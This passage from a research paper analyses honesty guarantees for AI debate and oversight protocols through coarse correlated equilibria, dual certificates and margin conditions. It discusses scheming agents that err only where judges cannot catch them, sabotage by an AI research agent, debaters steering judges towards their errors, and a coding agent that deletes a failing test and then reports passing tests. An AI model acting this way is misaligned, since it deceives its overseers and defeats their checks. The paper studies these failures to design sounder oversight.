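Every two-player constant-sum game satisfies (7) if $s^*$ can be randomised. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player has a strategy that earns at least some value $v$ against any opponent, and the second has one that earns at least $V-v$, so the two guarantees add up to $V$. Anagnostides and Sandholm point out that (7) is the same as the Minty property, a condition that optimisation theorists had studied separately.

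Their main result is that when a smoothness argument proves full efficiency, the players can learn a Nash equilibrium. The players use optimistic gradient descent, in which each player shifts its probabilities towards the actions that would have done better, assuming that the next round will resemble the last. Condition (7) implies that the sum of the players' regrets is never negative. The proof uses this to bound the players' total possible gain from deviating over the whole run, so they must be close to a Nash equilibrium in some round. In a two-player constant-sum game, a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to find a point where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

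This result covers the strategies played in a single round, whereas low regret alone constrains only average play. But it depends on the learning rule, since online mirror descent, a family that includes exponential weights, can fail to converge even when (7) holds. It also depends on the smoothness proof. Every three-player constant-sum game has a price of anarchy of 1, but no efficient algorithm can find a near-exact Nash equilibrium in all of them unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

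The theorem also does not establish whether the equilibrium is honest. The strategies in $s^*$ are the ones that do best against the judge. If the judge finds a certain lie more convincing than the truth, $s^*$ may contain that lie, and good learners will find it.

### Candidates for H

The letter $\mu$ has stood for both the distribution of questions and a smoothness parameter, so write $D$ for the distribution from here on. For a question $x$ and joint play $s$, let $h(x,s)$ be a number from 0 to 1 that measures honesty on that question. The honesty measure of the whole outcome is the average

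$$H(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[h(x,s)]. \qquad (8)$$

The aim is a guarantee that $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[H(s)]\ge 1-\delta$ in every CCE $\sigma$, with $\delta$ small. It remains to choose $h$.

**The answer is correct.** This measure sets $h=1$ if the first debater's answer is right and $h=0$ otherwise. Buhl and colleagues define honesty this way in their safety case, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same standard of success. The hard case is an honest mistake, because a model that gives a false answer it believes scores 0, the same as a liar. This errs on the side of safety, since a false answer can do damage whatever the model believed. But the guarantee then depends on ability as well as incentives. If the best available policy gets 95% of questions right, no payoffs can push $H$ above 0.95.

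Research papers and plans are harder to score because they are not simply right or wrong. Buhl and colleagues assess them through questions that a debate can settle, such as whether a paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative. They concede that a paper made of true but subtly misleading claims might pass.

**The verdict is correct.** Here $h=1$ if the judge reaches the right conclusion. This differs from the first measure if, for example, the first debater answers wrongly, the second exposes the error, and the judge rules for the second. The verdict is then right even though the answer is wrong. The difference hardly matters on a yes-or-no question, because the right answer follows from the verdict. But on an open question, knowing that a proposed design is flawed is not enough to produce a sound one.

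*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects to verdict accuracy for a different reason. It describes an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says, so there is no oversight. OpenTrust would still score very well, because current models are mostly truthful. In the paper's test on grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

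They propose measuring the incentive to be honest instead. Their *agent score difference* is the log-probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the agent argues for it, minus the log-probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the agent argues for that one. If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust it is zero. In a small demonstration with 100 questions, debate gave truthful agents a bigger advantage than any other protocol they tried.

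Their objection is strong when researchers measure accuracy only at the outcome they happen to observe, but much weaker against a bound over all equilibria. Under OpenTrust an agent earns the same reward for any answer, so always lying is an equilibrium too, and the lowest verdict accuracy across equilibria is zero. Verdict accuracy can therefore serve as $H$, provided the bound covers every equilibrium. The agent score difference compares payoffs in two situations rather than describing one outcome, so it cannot serve as $H$. It is closer to the margin, the payoff an agent gives up by playing dishonestly, which a proof would need as an input.

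**Every statement is true.** This measure misses deception that uses only true statements, although it looks stricter. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test and then truthfully report that its patch passes every test. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for misleading communication by language models, draws on a long line of research into how people mislead one another without saying anything false, for instance by choosing what to emphasise or what order to say it in. Language models can also be misled this way. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models often accepted unsupported claims after reading only truthful fragments.

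The measure can also be too harsh. A debater that makes 200 statements and gets one irrelevant date wrong would score 0. Scoring the fraction of true statements avoids this, but then a debater could tell one decisive lie among 199 truths and score 0.995.

Requiring all three conditions still leaves a gap. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters can report accurately and reach a correct verdict, yet still influence what the judge learns about other matters by choosing which truths to present and how to frame them. One could lower $h$ whenever this happens, but would then have to specify everything the judge should have learned.

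Whether the answer is correct is the most practical measure of honesty, because it matches the published theorems and the designer can tie it to the payoffs in many protocols. Unless stated otherwise, $H(s)$ is the probability that the first debater answers a random question correctly. In games where several systems report, such as the two-reporter game, it is the share of reports that are truthful. A high value rules out frequent wrong answers but not misleading ones.

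### Why a ratio that is good in auctions is poor here

Smoothness bounds often guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. A standard example is the first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Every equilibrium has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum welfare (surveyed in Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016, *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*). A simpler proof, in which each bidder considers bidding half its value, gives a bound of 1/2. The 63% bound also holds when a seller auctions many items separately and the bidders' preferences satisfy a standard condition. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) still cites it as the known guarantee for simultaneous auctions.

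Roughgarden and colleagues describe 63% of the possible value as "pretty good", and for auctions it is. To learn exactly what every bidder wants, a seller with 20 items would have to ask each bidder for over a million bids, one for every possible bundle. Selling the items one by one takes only 20 bids from each. The theorem guarantees that this simpler method loses at most 37% of the possible value, and it often loses much less.

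A guarantee of 63% means something different for honesty than for welfare. On yes-or-no questions, a guarantee of 50% is no better than guessing. At 63%, users would have to expect up to 37 wrong answers in every hundred, without knowing which ones. Errors also compound. If each of a task's ten steps has an independent 63% chance of being right, the whole task comes out right about 1% of the time.

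An honesty guarantee needs a small $\delta$ from the start, because repetition cannot be relied on to shrink it. Computer scientists can often accept a success rate like 63% from a randomised algorithm because they can run it many times and take a majority vote. If the errors are independent between runs, 101 runs on a yes-or-no question bring the success rate above 99%. But this requires a 63% chance of success on *each* question. A policy that is always right on 63% of questions and always wrong on the rest has the same $H$, and asking it again, or asking copies of the same model, would produce the same wrong answers.

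### Averages and individual questions

Even a small $\delta$ can hide a serious problem, because $H$ is an average. If $H(s)\ge 1-\delta$, then the error on any one question, weighted by the question's probability $D(x)$, is at most $\delta$. Therefore

$$h(x,s)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\delta}{D(x)}. \qquad (9)$$

For a question that comes up with probability $\delta$ or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. With $\delta=0.001$ and a million equally likely questions, a policy could be wrong every time on a thousand of them.

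Policies with the same $H$ can have very different costs, depending on which questions they get wrong. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns a critical security flaw, and a wrong answer there costs $1 million, while a wrong answer to any other question costs $10. Two policies that each err on 0.1% of questions both have $H=0.999$, but if one errs at random and the other errs on exactly the security questions, their average costs per question are about $1 and $1,000.

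Equilibrium conditions do little to prevent the second pattern, because a policy that lies only on rare questions loses little payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and those questions have total probability $q$, lying on them lowers the policy's expected payoff by at most $q$, so an ε-CCE can include these lies whenever $q\le\varepsilon$.

Weighting each error by the harm it causes helps. In the security example, the security questions would have 99% of the total weight, and the weighted $H$ of the second policy would be about 0.01 instead of 0.999. A proof would require the designer to weight the payoffs in the same way, for instance by asking security questions far more often in training. The designer can do this only by knowing in advance which questions are dangerous.

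A guarantee on each question would be better still, and some proof systems offer one against accepting wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, which try to convince a verifier that each answer is right. The verifier must resist every possible prover that argues for a wrong answer, while the model only has to succeed on average over questions. This division is sensible because rejecting a correct answer usually wastes some work, while accepting a wrong one can do harm. But it requires a verifier with exactly specified checks. The debate guarantees of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which have to work with human judgement, hold on average over the distribution of questions.

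### How a safety case uses an average

Buhl and colleagues show how an average guarantee can support a safety case for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues analyse is sabotage, such as faked data or false results.

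They write $\varepsilon'$ for the share of cases in which the agent errs at the end of training, and $\varepsilon$ for a somewhat larger share that it must not exceed in deployment. (Neither is the $\varepsilon$ of an ε-CCE.) The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
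3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

An honesty bound over all equilibria would supply the second claim, with $\delta=\varepsilon'$. The third claim is needed because $D$ changes. If some kind of question is 20 times as common in deployment as in training, the error rate could be up to 20 times as high, even if the agent's policy stays the same. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep running debate on the agent's answers and actions and retraining the agent on the results.

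The fourth claim restricts where developers can use the argument. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as the worst the agent could do, because a scheming agent might behave well wherever the judges can catch it and err only where they can't. Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions, $Z$, it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome.

An agent that takes $n$ actions makes at most $n\varepsilon$ errors on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance of $Z$ or more errors is at most $n\varepsilon/Z$, even if the errors are coordinated. With 10,000 actions and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the agent makes at most ten errors on average. If sabotage takes 1,000 bad actions, its probability is at most 1%, but if it takes only ten, the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. The resets also matter because without them, errors from separate runs could add up to $Z$.

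More formally, a setting is low-stakes if $rk$ is small compared with the total value at stake, where $r$ is the most harm a single decision can do and $k$ is the delay before retraining. Over $T$ decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

$$r\,k\,\sqrt T\;+\;r\,\varepsilon'\,T.$$

The first term comes from the delay in correcting the agent, and its share of the loss per decision shrinks over time. The second comes from errors that remain in equilibrium, and it grows in proportion to $T$ however long training continues. When one action can cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating and checking many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they say this would only partly solve the problem.

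### The judgements behind H

All of this assumes that "correct" means correct in reality. But in the theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an answer is correct if it has a proof that passes a checking procedure, which can consult an oracle that stands for human judgement. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of claim, this definition includes their error, so a model scores $H=1$ when it repeats the error and loses when it corrects it.

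Buhl and colleagues divide the problem in two, since their protocol uses a model that simulates human judges. People must have bounded systematic error about reality, and the simulation must have bounded systematic error about people. Suppose human judgement would lead to the wrong final answer on a fraction $\beta_1$ of questions, and the simulation would lead to a different answer from the human one on a fraction $\beta_2$. An answer is wrong in reality only if it differs from the simulated standard, or the simulated standard differs from the human one, or the human one differs from the truth. The real error rate is therefore at most

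$$\delta+\beta_1+\beta_2. \qquad (10)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1%, $\beta_1$ is 2% and $\beta_2$ is 1%, the guarantee is 96.9%, not the 99.9% that $\delta$ alone would give. Better training against the same judge can reduce only $\delta$.

The two $\beta$s are also hard to estimate, because they refer to final answers. Judges in recursive debate see only a few small claims, and debaters help choose which ones. A judge who is wrong about 1% of such claims could get far more than 1% of debates wrong if a dishonest debater steers towards the claims the judge gets wrong. A debater can also exploit the structure of the argument without any judge making a mistake, for example by defining a term differently in two subclaims, so that each looks right on its own but the conclusion is false.

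Buhl and colleagues propose running trial debates in fields like mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers, but they warn that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

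## The exact payoff condition for a bound over all equilibria

The conditions that define a CCE are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, and so is expected honesty. Finding the least honest CCE of a finite game is therefore a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, whose solutions give bounds on the original. For honesty, the dual gives an inequality on payoffs much like smoothness, but one that can always prove the best bound that holds in every CCE.

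Nadav and Roughgarden (2010), in *The Limits of Smoothness*, worked out this method for the price of anarchy, where the objective is the players' total cost. Replacing total cost with $H$ changes only the function to minimise, and *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* gives a similar program for any performance measure. The results on honesty below are short derivations from these two papers, and nobody appears to have published them in this form.

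### The worst equilibrium as a linear program

Write

$$g_{i,a}(s)=u_i(a,s_{-i})-u_i(s)$$

for what player $i$ would gain at outcome $s$ by playing the fixed strategy $a$ instead. The number is negative if the switch would lose. A distribution $\sigma$ is a CCE exactly when none of these gains is positive on average, so the lowest honesty in any CCE is the solution to

$$\min_{\sigma\ge0}\ \sum_s \sigma(s)H(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s\sigma(s)=1,\quad \sum_s \sigma(s)\,g_{i,a}(s)\le 0\ \text{ for all } i,a. \qquad (11)$$

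To find the dual, imagine an adversary who picks the distribution and wants honesty to be low. We could forbid every distribution in which some deviation gains on average. Alternatively, we could allow all distributions but charge the adversary a price $y_{i,a}\ge 0$ for each unit that player $i$ would gain by switching to $a$, and refund the same price for each unit that $i$ would lose. At outcome $s$ the adversary then pays $H(s)$ plus the weighted sum of the gains. In a CCE the average gains are zero or negative, so the charges cannot raise the average payment above the average honesty. Whatever the prices, the payment at the cheapest outcome is therefore a lower bound on honesty in every CCE. The dual program looks for the prices that make this bound as high as possible:

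$$\max_{\theta,\;y\ge0}\ \theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(s)+\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\,g_{i,a}(s)\;\ge\;\theta\ \text{ for every outcome } s. \qquad (12)$$

**Theorem.** In a finite game, $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[H(s)]\ge\theta$ for every CCE $\sigma$ if and only if there are weights $y\ge0$ that satisfy (12).

The "if" direction takes three lines. Let $\sigma$ be a CCE and average (12) over it:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(s)]+\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\,\mathbb{E}[g_{i,a}(s)]\;\ge\;\theta.$$

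Each $\mathbb{E}[g_{i,a}(s)]$ is at most zero because $\sigma$ is a CCE, and each weight is non-negative, so the sum is at most zero. Hence $\mathbb{E}[H(s)]\ge\theta$.

The converse uses the strong duality theorem of linear programming. If a linear minimization program is feasible and its objective is bounded below, then the program and its dual have the same optimal value, and some dual solution attains it. Program (11) is feasible because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is also a CCE, and its objective is bounded below because $H$ is never negative. So if every CCE has honesty of at least $\theta$, some set of weights proves it.

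Nadav and Roughgarden call such a set of weights a **dual certificate**. By the converse, if no weights work for $\theta=0.9$, the game has a CCE with honesty below 0.9, so no other proof can establish 0.9 as a bound over all CCE.

We can also write (12) as

$$\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\,g_{i,a}(s)\;\ge\;\theta-H(s).$$

In every outcome where honesty falls short of $\theta$, some player must gain from a deviation fixed in advance, and the weighted gains must be at least as large as the shortfall. The same weights must work for all outcomes, so the analyst cannot adjust them after seeing how the players cheat.

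Pure Nash equilibria give a quick test of a proposed bound $\theta$. No player gains by deviating from such an equilibrium, so the left-hand side is zero or negative and $\theta$ can be no higher than the equilibrium's honesty. In the two-reporter game, all-lie is a Nash equilibrium with $H=0$, so no certificate can prove a bound above zero.

### A worked certificate

In the modified version of that game, the first reporter earns 1 for the truth and 0 for a lie, while the second still earns 1 for a match. Let $H$ be the share of truthful reports. We need only the deviations to truth.

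| First report, second report | $H$ | First reporter's gain from truth | Second reporter's gain from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth, truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| truth, lie | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| lie, truth | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| lie, lie | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To prove $\theta=1$, we need weights $y_1$ and $y_2$ that satisfy (12) in every row. The second row requires $y_2\ge 1/2$, the third $y_1\ge1/2$, and the last $y_1-y_2\ge1$. The smallest weights that meet all three are $y_1=3/2$ and $y_2=1/2$, so every CCE is fully honest. The first reporter needs the larger weight because in the last row, where both lie, the second reporter would lose by telling the truth, and the first reporter's gain has to make up for both that loss and the missing honesty.

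### What approximate equilibria lose

In an ε-CCE each average gain can be as high as $\varepsilon$. The same three lines then give

$$\mathbb{E}[H(s)]\;\ge\;\theta-\varepsilon\,Y,\qquad Y=\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}. \qquad (13)$$

Imperfect learning therefore lowers the honesty bound by $Y\varepsilon$, where $Y$ is the total weight. In the worked example $Y=2$, so honesty is at least $1-2\varepsilon$. This bound is exact for small $\varepsilon$. If both reporters lie together with probability $\varepsilon$, the second alone lies with probability $2\varepsilon$, and both tell the truth otherwise, then each would gain exactly $\varepsilon$ by always telling the truth, and $H=1-2\varepsilon$.

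The proof uses only the deviations that have nonzero weight $y_{i,a}$. This matters a lot in practice, because an ε-CCE requires low regret against every strategy, and a language model has an astronomical number of them. If $r_{i,a}$ is player $i$'s regret against the single strategy $a$ over a training run, then average honesty over the run is at least $\theta-\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}r_{i,a}$. In the example, we only need to measure how much more each of the two reporters would have earned by always telling the truth. A large regret against some other strategy doesn't weaken the bound.

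### Smoothness as equal weights on one target

Classical smoothness is the special case of (12) in which the objective is welfare and every player has the same weight on one deviation, its part of the optimal outcome $s^*$. Put $W$ in place of $H$ and set each of these $k$ weights to $1/(1+\mu)$. The left-hand side of (12) becomes

$$W(s)+\frac{1}{1+\mu}\Big(\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})-W(s)\Big)=\frac{1}{1+\mu}\Big(\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})+\mu W(s)\Big).$$

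The smoothness inequality (3) makes the right-hand side at least $\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}W(s^*)$, which is the familiar bound. The total weight is $k/(1+\mu)$, so (13) also gives the same loss of $k\varepsilon/(1+\mu)$ as (5).

Equal weights can give a weaker bound than separate weights for each player. Nadav and Roughgarden show this in a small game with two jobs and two machines, and they note that the gap between the two kinds of bound can be arbitrarily large. In the modified two-reporter game, equal weights on truth prove nothing, because when both reporters lie, one would gain 1 by switching and the other would lose 1, so the gains cancel and $\theta$ cannot exceed 0. The weights 3/2 and 1/2 prove full honesty in the same game.

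Nadav and Roughgarden also find that giving players separate weights doesn't help in symmetric games, where all players have the same strategies and only the number of players who choose each strategy matters. In many oversight protocols the players have different roles, such as proposing an answer and criticising it, so there is no reason to require the same weight for every player.

### Objectives that are not the sum of payoffs

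Others have already extended smoothness beyond welfare. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) study tolls in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*. A toll changes what each driver pays, but the planner still cares only about total delay, so the drivers' costs no longer add up to the planner's objective. Chandan and colleagues prove that when the players' costs add up to more than the objective at every outcome, the best bound from ordinary smoothness is strictly worse than the true price of anarchy. When they add up to less, as they can with a rebate, ordinary smoothness doesn't apply.

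Their remedy, *generalized smoothness*, compares the objective with the players' gains instead of their total payoff. In terms of payoffs, the condition for an objective $W$ of any kind is

$$\sum_i\big[u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\big]+W(s)\;\ge\;\lambda\,W(s^*)-\mu\,W(s). \qquad (14)$$

The expected gains are at most zero in a CCE, so averaging this over a CCE gives $\mathbb{E}[W]\ge\lambda W(s^*)-\mu\,\mathbb{E}[W]$, and again $\mathbb{E}[W]\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}W(s^*)$. The condition is still an equal-weights certificate, but it no longer restricts the sum of the payoffs.

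The best bound from generalized smoothness does not change if the designer adds a constant bonus to a player's reward or multiplies all rewards by the same factor. It therefore avoids the flaw in the ratio for $W=1+H$, which depended on the size of the prize. With a judge who flips a coin, every expected gain is zero whatever the prize, and the bound on $H$ is correctly zero.

Chandan and colleagues also use their condition in a linear program that computes the best possible incentives for a broad class of congestion games. This works because weights and payoffs appear in the condition only as products, so we can fix the weights at 1. The inequality is then linear in the payoffs, and a computer can search for payoffs that satisfy it. The designer of a small oversight protocol could search for rewards in the same way, but only among rewards that the judge can work out from what it sees.

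Auction revenue is another precedent. A single bidder in a first-price auction with no minimum price can bid nothing and win. Welfare is maximized because the only person who wants the item gets it, but the seller earns nothing. As with debate, a perfect guarantee on welfare does not prevent complete failure on the quantity that matters. Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2014), in *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue*, adapted smoothness to revenue. Roughgarden and colleagues describe the result for settings where each bidder's private information is a single number. A stronger condition than ordinary smoothness bounds expected revenue in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and a seller who changes the rules of a single-item first-price auction by adding a suitable minimum price earns at least a quarter of the maximum. However, a quarter of the maximum would be useless for honesty, and the result covers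 only Bayes-Nash equilibria, a smaller set than the CCEs.

*Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (Nguyen, 2017) also uses duality to recover smoothness, but its linear program describes the planner's search for the best outcome, and the equilibrium supplies a solution to the dual. This is useful when the optimum is hard to compute, as it often is in auctions. For honesty, we usually already know that the optimum is $H=1$. The difficulty is in the set of equilibria, so the equilibrium conditions belong in the program itself, as in (11).

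### The margin condition

Honesty needs a bound close to 1, and there is a simple condition that gives one. Let $\hat s_i$ be player $i$'s honest strategy. Since $\delta$ already stands for the shortfall in honesty, write $\gamma$ for the margin. Suppose that for some player $i$ and some $\gamma>0$,

$$u_i(\hat s_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\big(1-H(s)\big)\qquad\text{for every outcome } s. \qquad (15)$$

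Give the deviation to $\hat s_i$ a weight of $1/\gamma$ and every other deviation a weight of zero. The left-hand side of (12) is then at least $H(s)+(1-H(s))=1$, so $\theta=1$. Every CCE is fully honest, and in every ε-CCE

$$\mathbb{E}[H(s)]\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}. \qquad (16)$$

If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the margin $\gamma$ is 0.2, an ε-CCE with $\varepsilon=0.01$ has honesty of at least 95%. A guarantee of 99.9% would require $\varepsilon=0.0002$. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ by ten.

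Sometimes no single player satisfies (15), but the gains of all $k$ players from switching to honesty add up to at least $\gamma(1-H(s))$. Each player then gets a weight of $1/\gamma$, and the loss is $k\varepsilon/\gamma$. This version is generalized smoothness with $H$ as the objective, a fully honest target and $\lambda=1+\mu=\gamma$.

The condition is easier to check one question at a time, because a policy's payoff and $H$ are both averages over questions. Suppose that, whatever the opponent does, the honest policy would earn at least $\gamma$ more than the given policy on each question the given policy gets wrong, and no less on each question it gets right. Averaging over the questions then gives (15), with $H$ as the share of correct answers.

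The requirement about correct answers is easy to overlook. A policy can be right for bad reasons or write in a style that the judge likes, and switching to the honest policy might then lose a little. Let this loss be at most $\eta$ on average, so that the gain from switching is at least $\gamma(1-H(s))-\eta$. Averaging over an ε-CCE gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H(s)]\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon+\eta}{\gamma}. \qquad (17)$$

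A flaw in the judge therefore weakens the guarantee as much as a failure of learning does. With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=\eta=0.01$, the flaw lowers the guarantee from 95% to 90%, and longer training can recover only half of the 10-point shortfall from 100%.

### Why a vanishing margin is a problem

If $\gamma=0$, condition (15) requires only that honesty never loses. The weight $1/\gamma$ is then infinite, and no finite weight can replace it in general. The coin-flipping judge meets the condition with $\gamma=0$, and so does the game in which two reporters earn 1 only if both tell the truth. In both cases, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to lie, so $\theta$ cannot exceed zero.

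A margin can also be positive everywhere and yet fade as lies become rare. Suppose a judge notices lies only as part of a pattern, so that a model that lies on a fraction $t$ of questions gets caught on each lie with probability $t$ and then loses 1. Honesty would gain the model $t^2$ on average. In an exact CCE the average of $t^2$ is at most zero, so the model never lies. But in an ε-CCE the average of $t^2$ can be as high as $\varepsilon$. Since the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, the bound is

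$$\mathbb{E}[H(s)]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

A model that always lies on a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of questions attains this bound. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the model could lie on 1% of questions, compared with 0.01% if the margin were 1 on every lie. The best certificate in this example depends on $\varepsilon$. It has a weight of $1/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)$, so the total weight has to grow as the required honesty approaches 1. A proof that covers only exact equilibria would not reveal this problem, because the fraction of lies is 0 when $\varepsilon=0$.

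### Lies can survive even when a better strategy always exists

Surprisingly, it isn't enough to replace (15) with the weaker condition that every dishonest strategy is strictly dominated by *some* honest strategy, even though a player who lies could then always do better by being honest in some way.

Suppose two systems both know the answer to a question. Each writes a true or false report, in prose or as a table. Each earns 1 if the two formats match, and the judge fines each false report $c=0.4$. A true report strictly dominates a false one in the same format, since the fine applies whatever the other system does.

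Now suppose that both systems lie in prose half of the time and in a table the other half. Their formats always match, so each earns $1-0.4=0.6$. A system that instead always told the truth in one format, whether prose or a table, would match only half of the time and earn 0.5. Neither system can gain from a fixed deviation, so this is a CCE in which $H=0$.

*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a game with these payoffs as an example of a CCE that puts weight only on strictly dominated strategies. A system would gain 0.4 every time by telling the truth in whichever format the other system is using. A CCE doesn't rule out this gain because it only considers deviations to a fixed strategy, and this one depends on which format comes up. A correlated equilibrium does rule out gains from such deviations, so none of this game's correlated equilibria contains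 a lie.

A larger fine helps, but less than one might expect. For $c\ge 1/2$, the lowest honesty in any CCE is exactly

$$1-\frac{1}{2c}.$$

A certificate with a weight of $1/(4c)$ on each of the four truthful strategies, two per system, proves that honesty cannot be lower. The systems can reach this level by matching formats as before and both lying with probability $1/(2c)$. Their average fine is then 1/2, so each earns 1/2, and a fixed truthful strategy earns no more. Coordination is worth 1/2 to each system, and they can lie until fines use up all of this surplus. They can therefore lie half of the time when the fine equals the prize, and 10% of the time when it is five times the prize.

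The judge can solve the problem by requiring prose, which leaves only one honest strategy. That strategy gains at least $c$ against any lie, so the share of lies in an ε-CCE is at most $\varepsilon/c$, however small the fine. It therefore matters that (15) compares every form of dishonesty with the same honest strategy. Protocol designers have reason to remove any choice that is irrelevant to honesty but that players can profit from coordinating on.

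When strategies are whole policies, some of this coordination is harmless. For example, two models might choose the format based on the first letter of the question. A truthful policy that uses the same rule is a single fixed strategy that gains 0.4 on every question, so the pattern is not a CCE. Lying can persist only if the coordination changes between training rounds in a way that no fixed policy can copy.

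Smoothness doesn't rule out dominated play either. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* gives an example with two drivers and two roads, where a driver's delay equals the number of drivers on the road. Each driver can also choose to pay a toll of less than 1/2, which gains them nothing. In one CCE, the drivers always take different roads and always pay the toll. Each has a cost of 1 plus the toll, while a driver who stuck to one road without paying would have an average cost of 1.5. The smoothness bound of 5/2 holds in every CCE, including this one, where both drivers always play a strictly dominated strategy.

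### Whether learning reaches these equilibria

Players can have low regret and still follow such patterns. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that for any CCE with rational probabilities, there are learning algorithms that converge to it when played together and have vanishing regret against any opponent. Each player follows a stored schedule of moves and checks that its payoffs match what it expected. If they ever differ, it switches permanently to a standard low-regret algorithm. With such algorithms, average regret falls in proportion to $1/T$ even when every player uses a dominated strategy in every round.

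These algorithms are contrived, and more natural ones behave better. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study a class of learners for two-player games that choose only among strategies they regret not having played more. One example is regret matching, which plays each strategy with probability proportional to its regret. Once a player's largest regret falls below $\varepsilon$, every strategy it still chooses is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated strategy is worse than the best reply by at least a fixed amount, so the player eventually stops using it. Their result also covers exponential weights. In the game with two formats, all these learners would stop lying, even if the fine were tiny.

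*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) similarly connects *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely play a strategy whose past payoff is clearly worse than another's, to a smaller set of CCEs. In this set, players avoid strategies that are weakly dominated given how their opponents play. For these algorithms, a bound based on the worst CCE can be much too pessimistic. But using the smaller set requires knowing how the models learn as well as how much regret they have.

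A certificate can also describe the path of learning. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* shows that dual solutions act as generalised Lyapunov functions, quantities that track a game's progress under gradient ascent. For the certificates in (12), we can write one down explicitly. Let $x_i$ be the list of probabilities with which player $i$ plays each strategy, let $e_a$ be the list that puts probability 1 on $a$, and define

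$$V(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\,\lVert x_i-e_a\rVert^2.$$

This is a weighted distance from the strategies that carry weight in the certificate. Suppose the players randomise independently and each continuously moves its probabilities in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, all at the same speed. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so as long as they stay between 0 and 1,

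$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\big[u_i(a,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big]\;\le\;H(x)-\theta,$$

where the inequality is (12) averaged over the players' random choices. When a probability reaches 0 or 1, the players have to stay within the allowed range, which can only make $V$ fall faster. So whenever honesty is below $\theta$, the players move closer to the certificate's strategies, at a rate at least equal to the shortfall.

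Since $V$ starts no higher than the total weight $Y$ and cannot become negative, the total shortfall over the run is at most $Y$. Average honesty over a run of length $\tau$ is therefore at least $\theta-Y/\tau$. If $\theta=1$, total dishonesty is at most $Y$, however long the run lasts.

The result applies to players who adjust the probability of each strategy separately. Training a neural network adjusts weights that affect its behaviour on many questions at once, so a step that raises its payoff might not bring it closer to the honest policy.

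## Bounding honesty in debate with a fixed judge

Debate with a fixed judge has a dual certificate that uses only two deviations, one for each debater. The certificate works because the debaters compete for a fixed prize.

Alice is the debater that answers the question, and Bob is the one that challenges the answer. Their policies are $a$ and $b$. Alice's payoff is $u(a,b)$, the probability that she wins on a random question, and Bob's is $1-u(a,b)$. From here on, $s$ stands for soundness, defined below, rather than joint play.

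### Every CCE pays the value of the game

By the minimax theorem, the game has a value $v$. Alice has a strategy $a^*$ that wins with probability at least $v$ against every Bob, and Bob has a strategy $b^*$ that holds every Alice to at most $v$. Both may be randomised. Now let $\sigma$ be any CCE. Alice doesn't gain by switching to $a^*$, and Bob doesn't gain by switching to $b^*$, so

$$v\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[u(a^*,b)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[u(a,b)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[u(a,b^*)]\;\le\;v.$$

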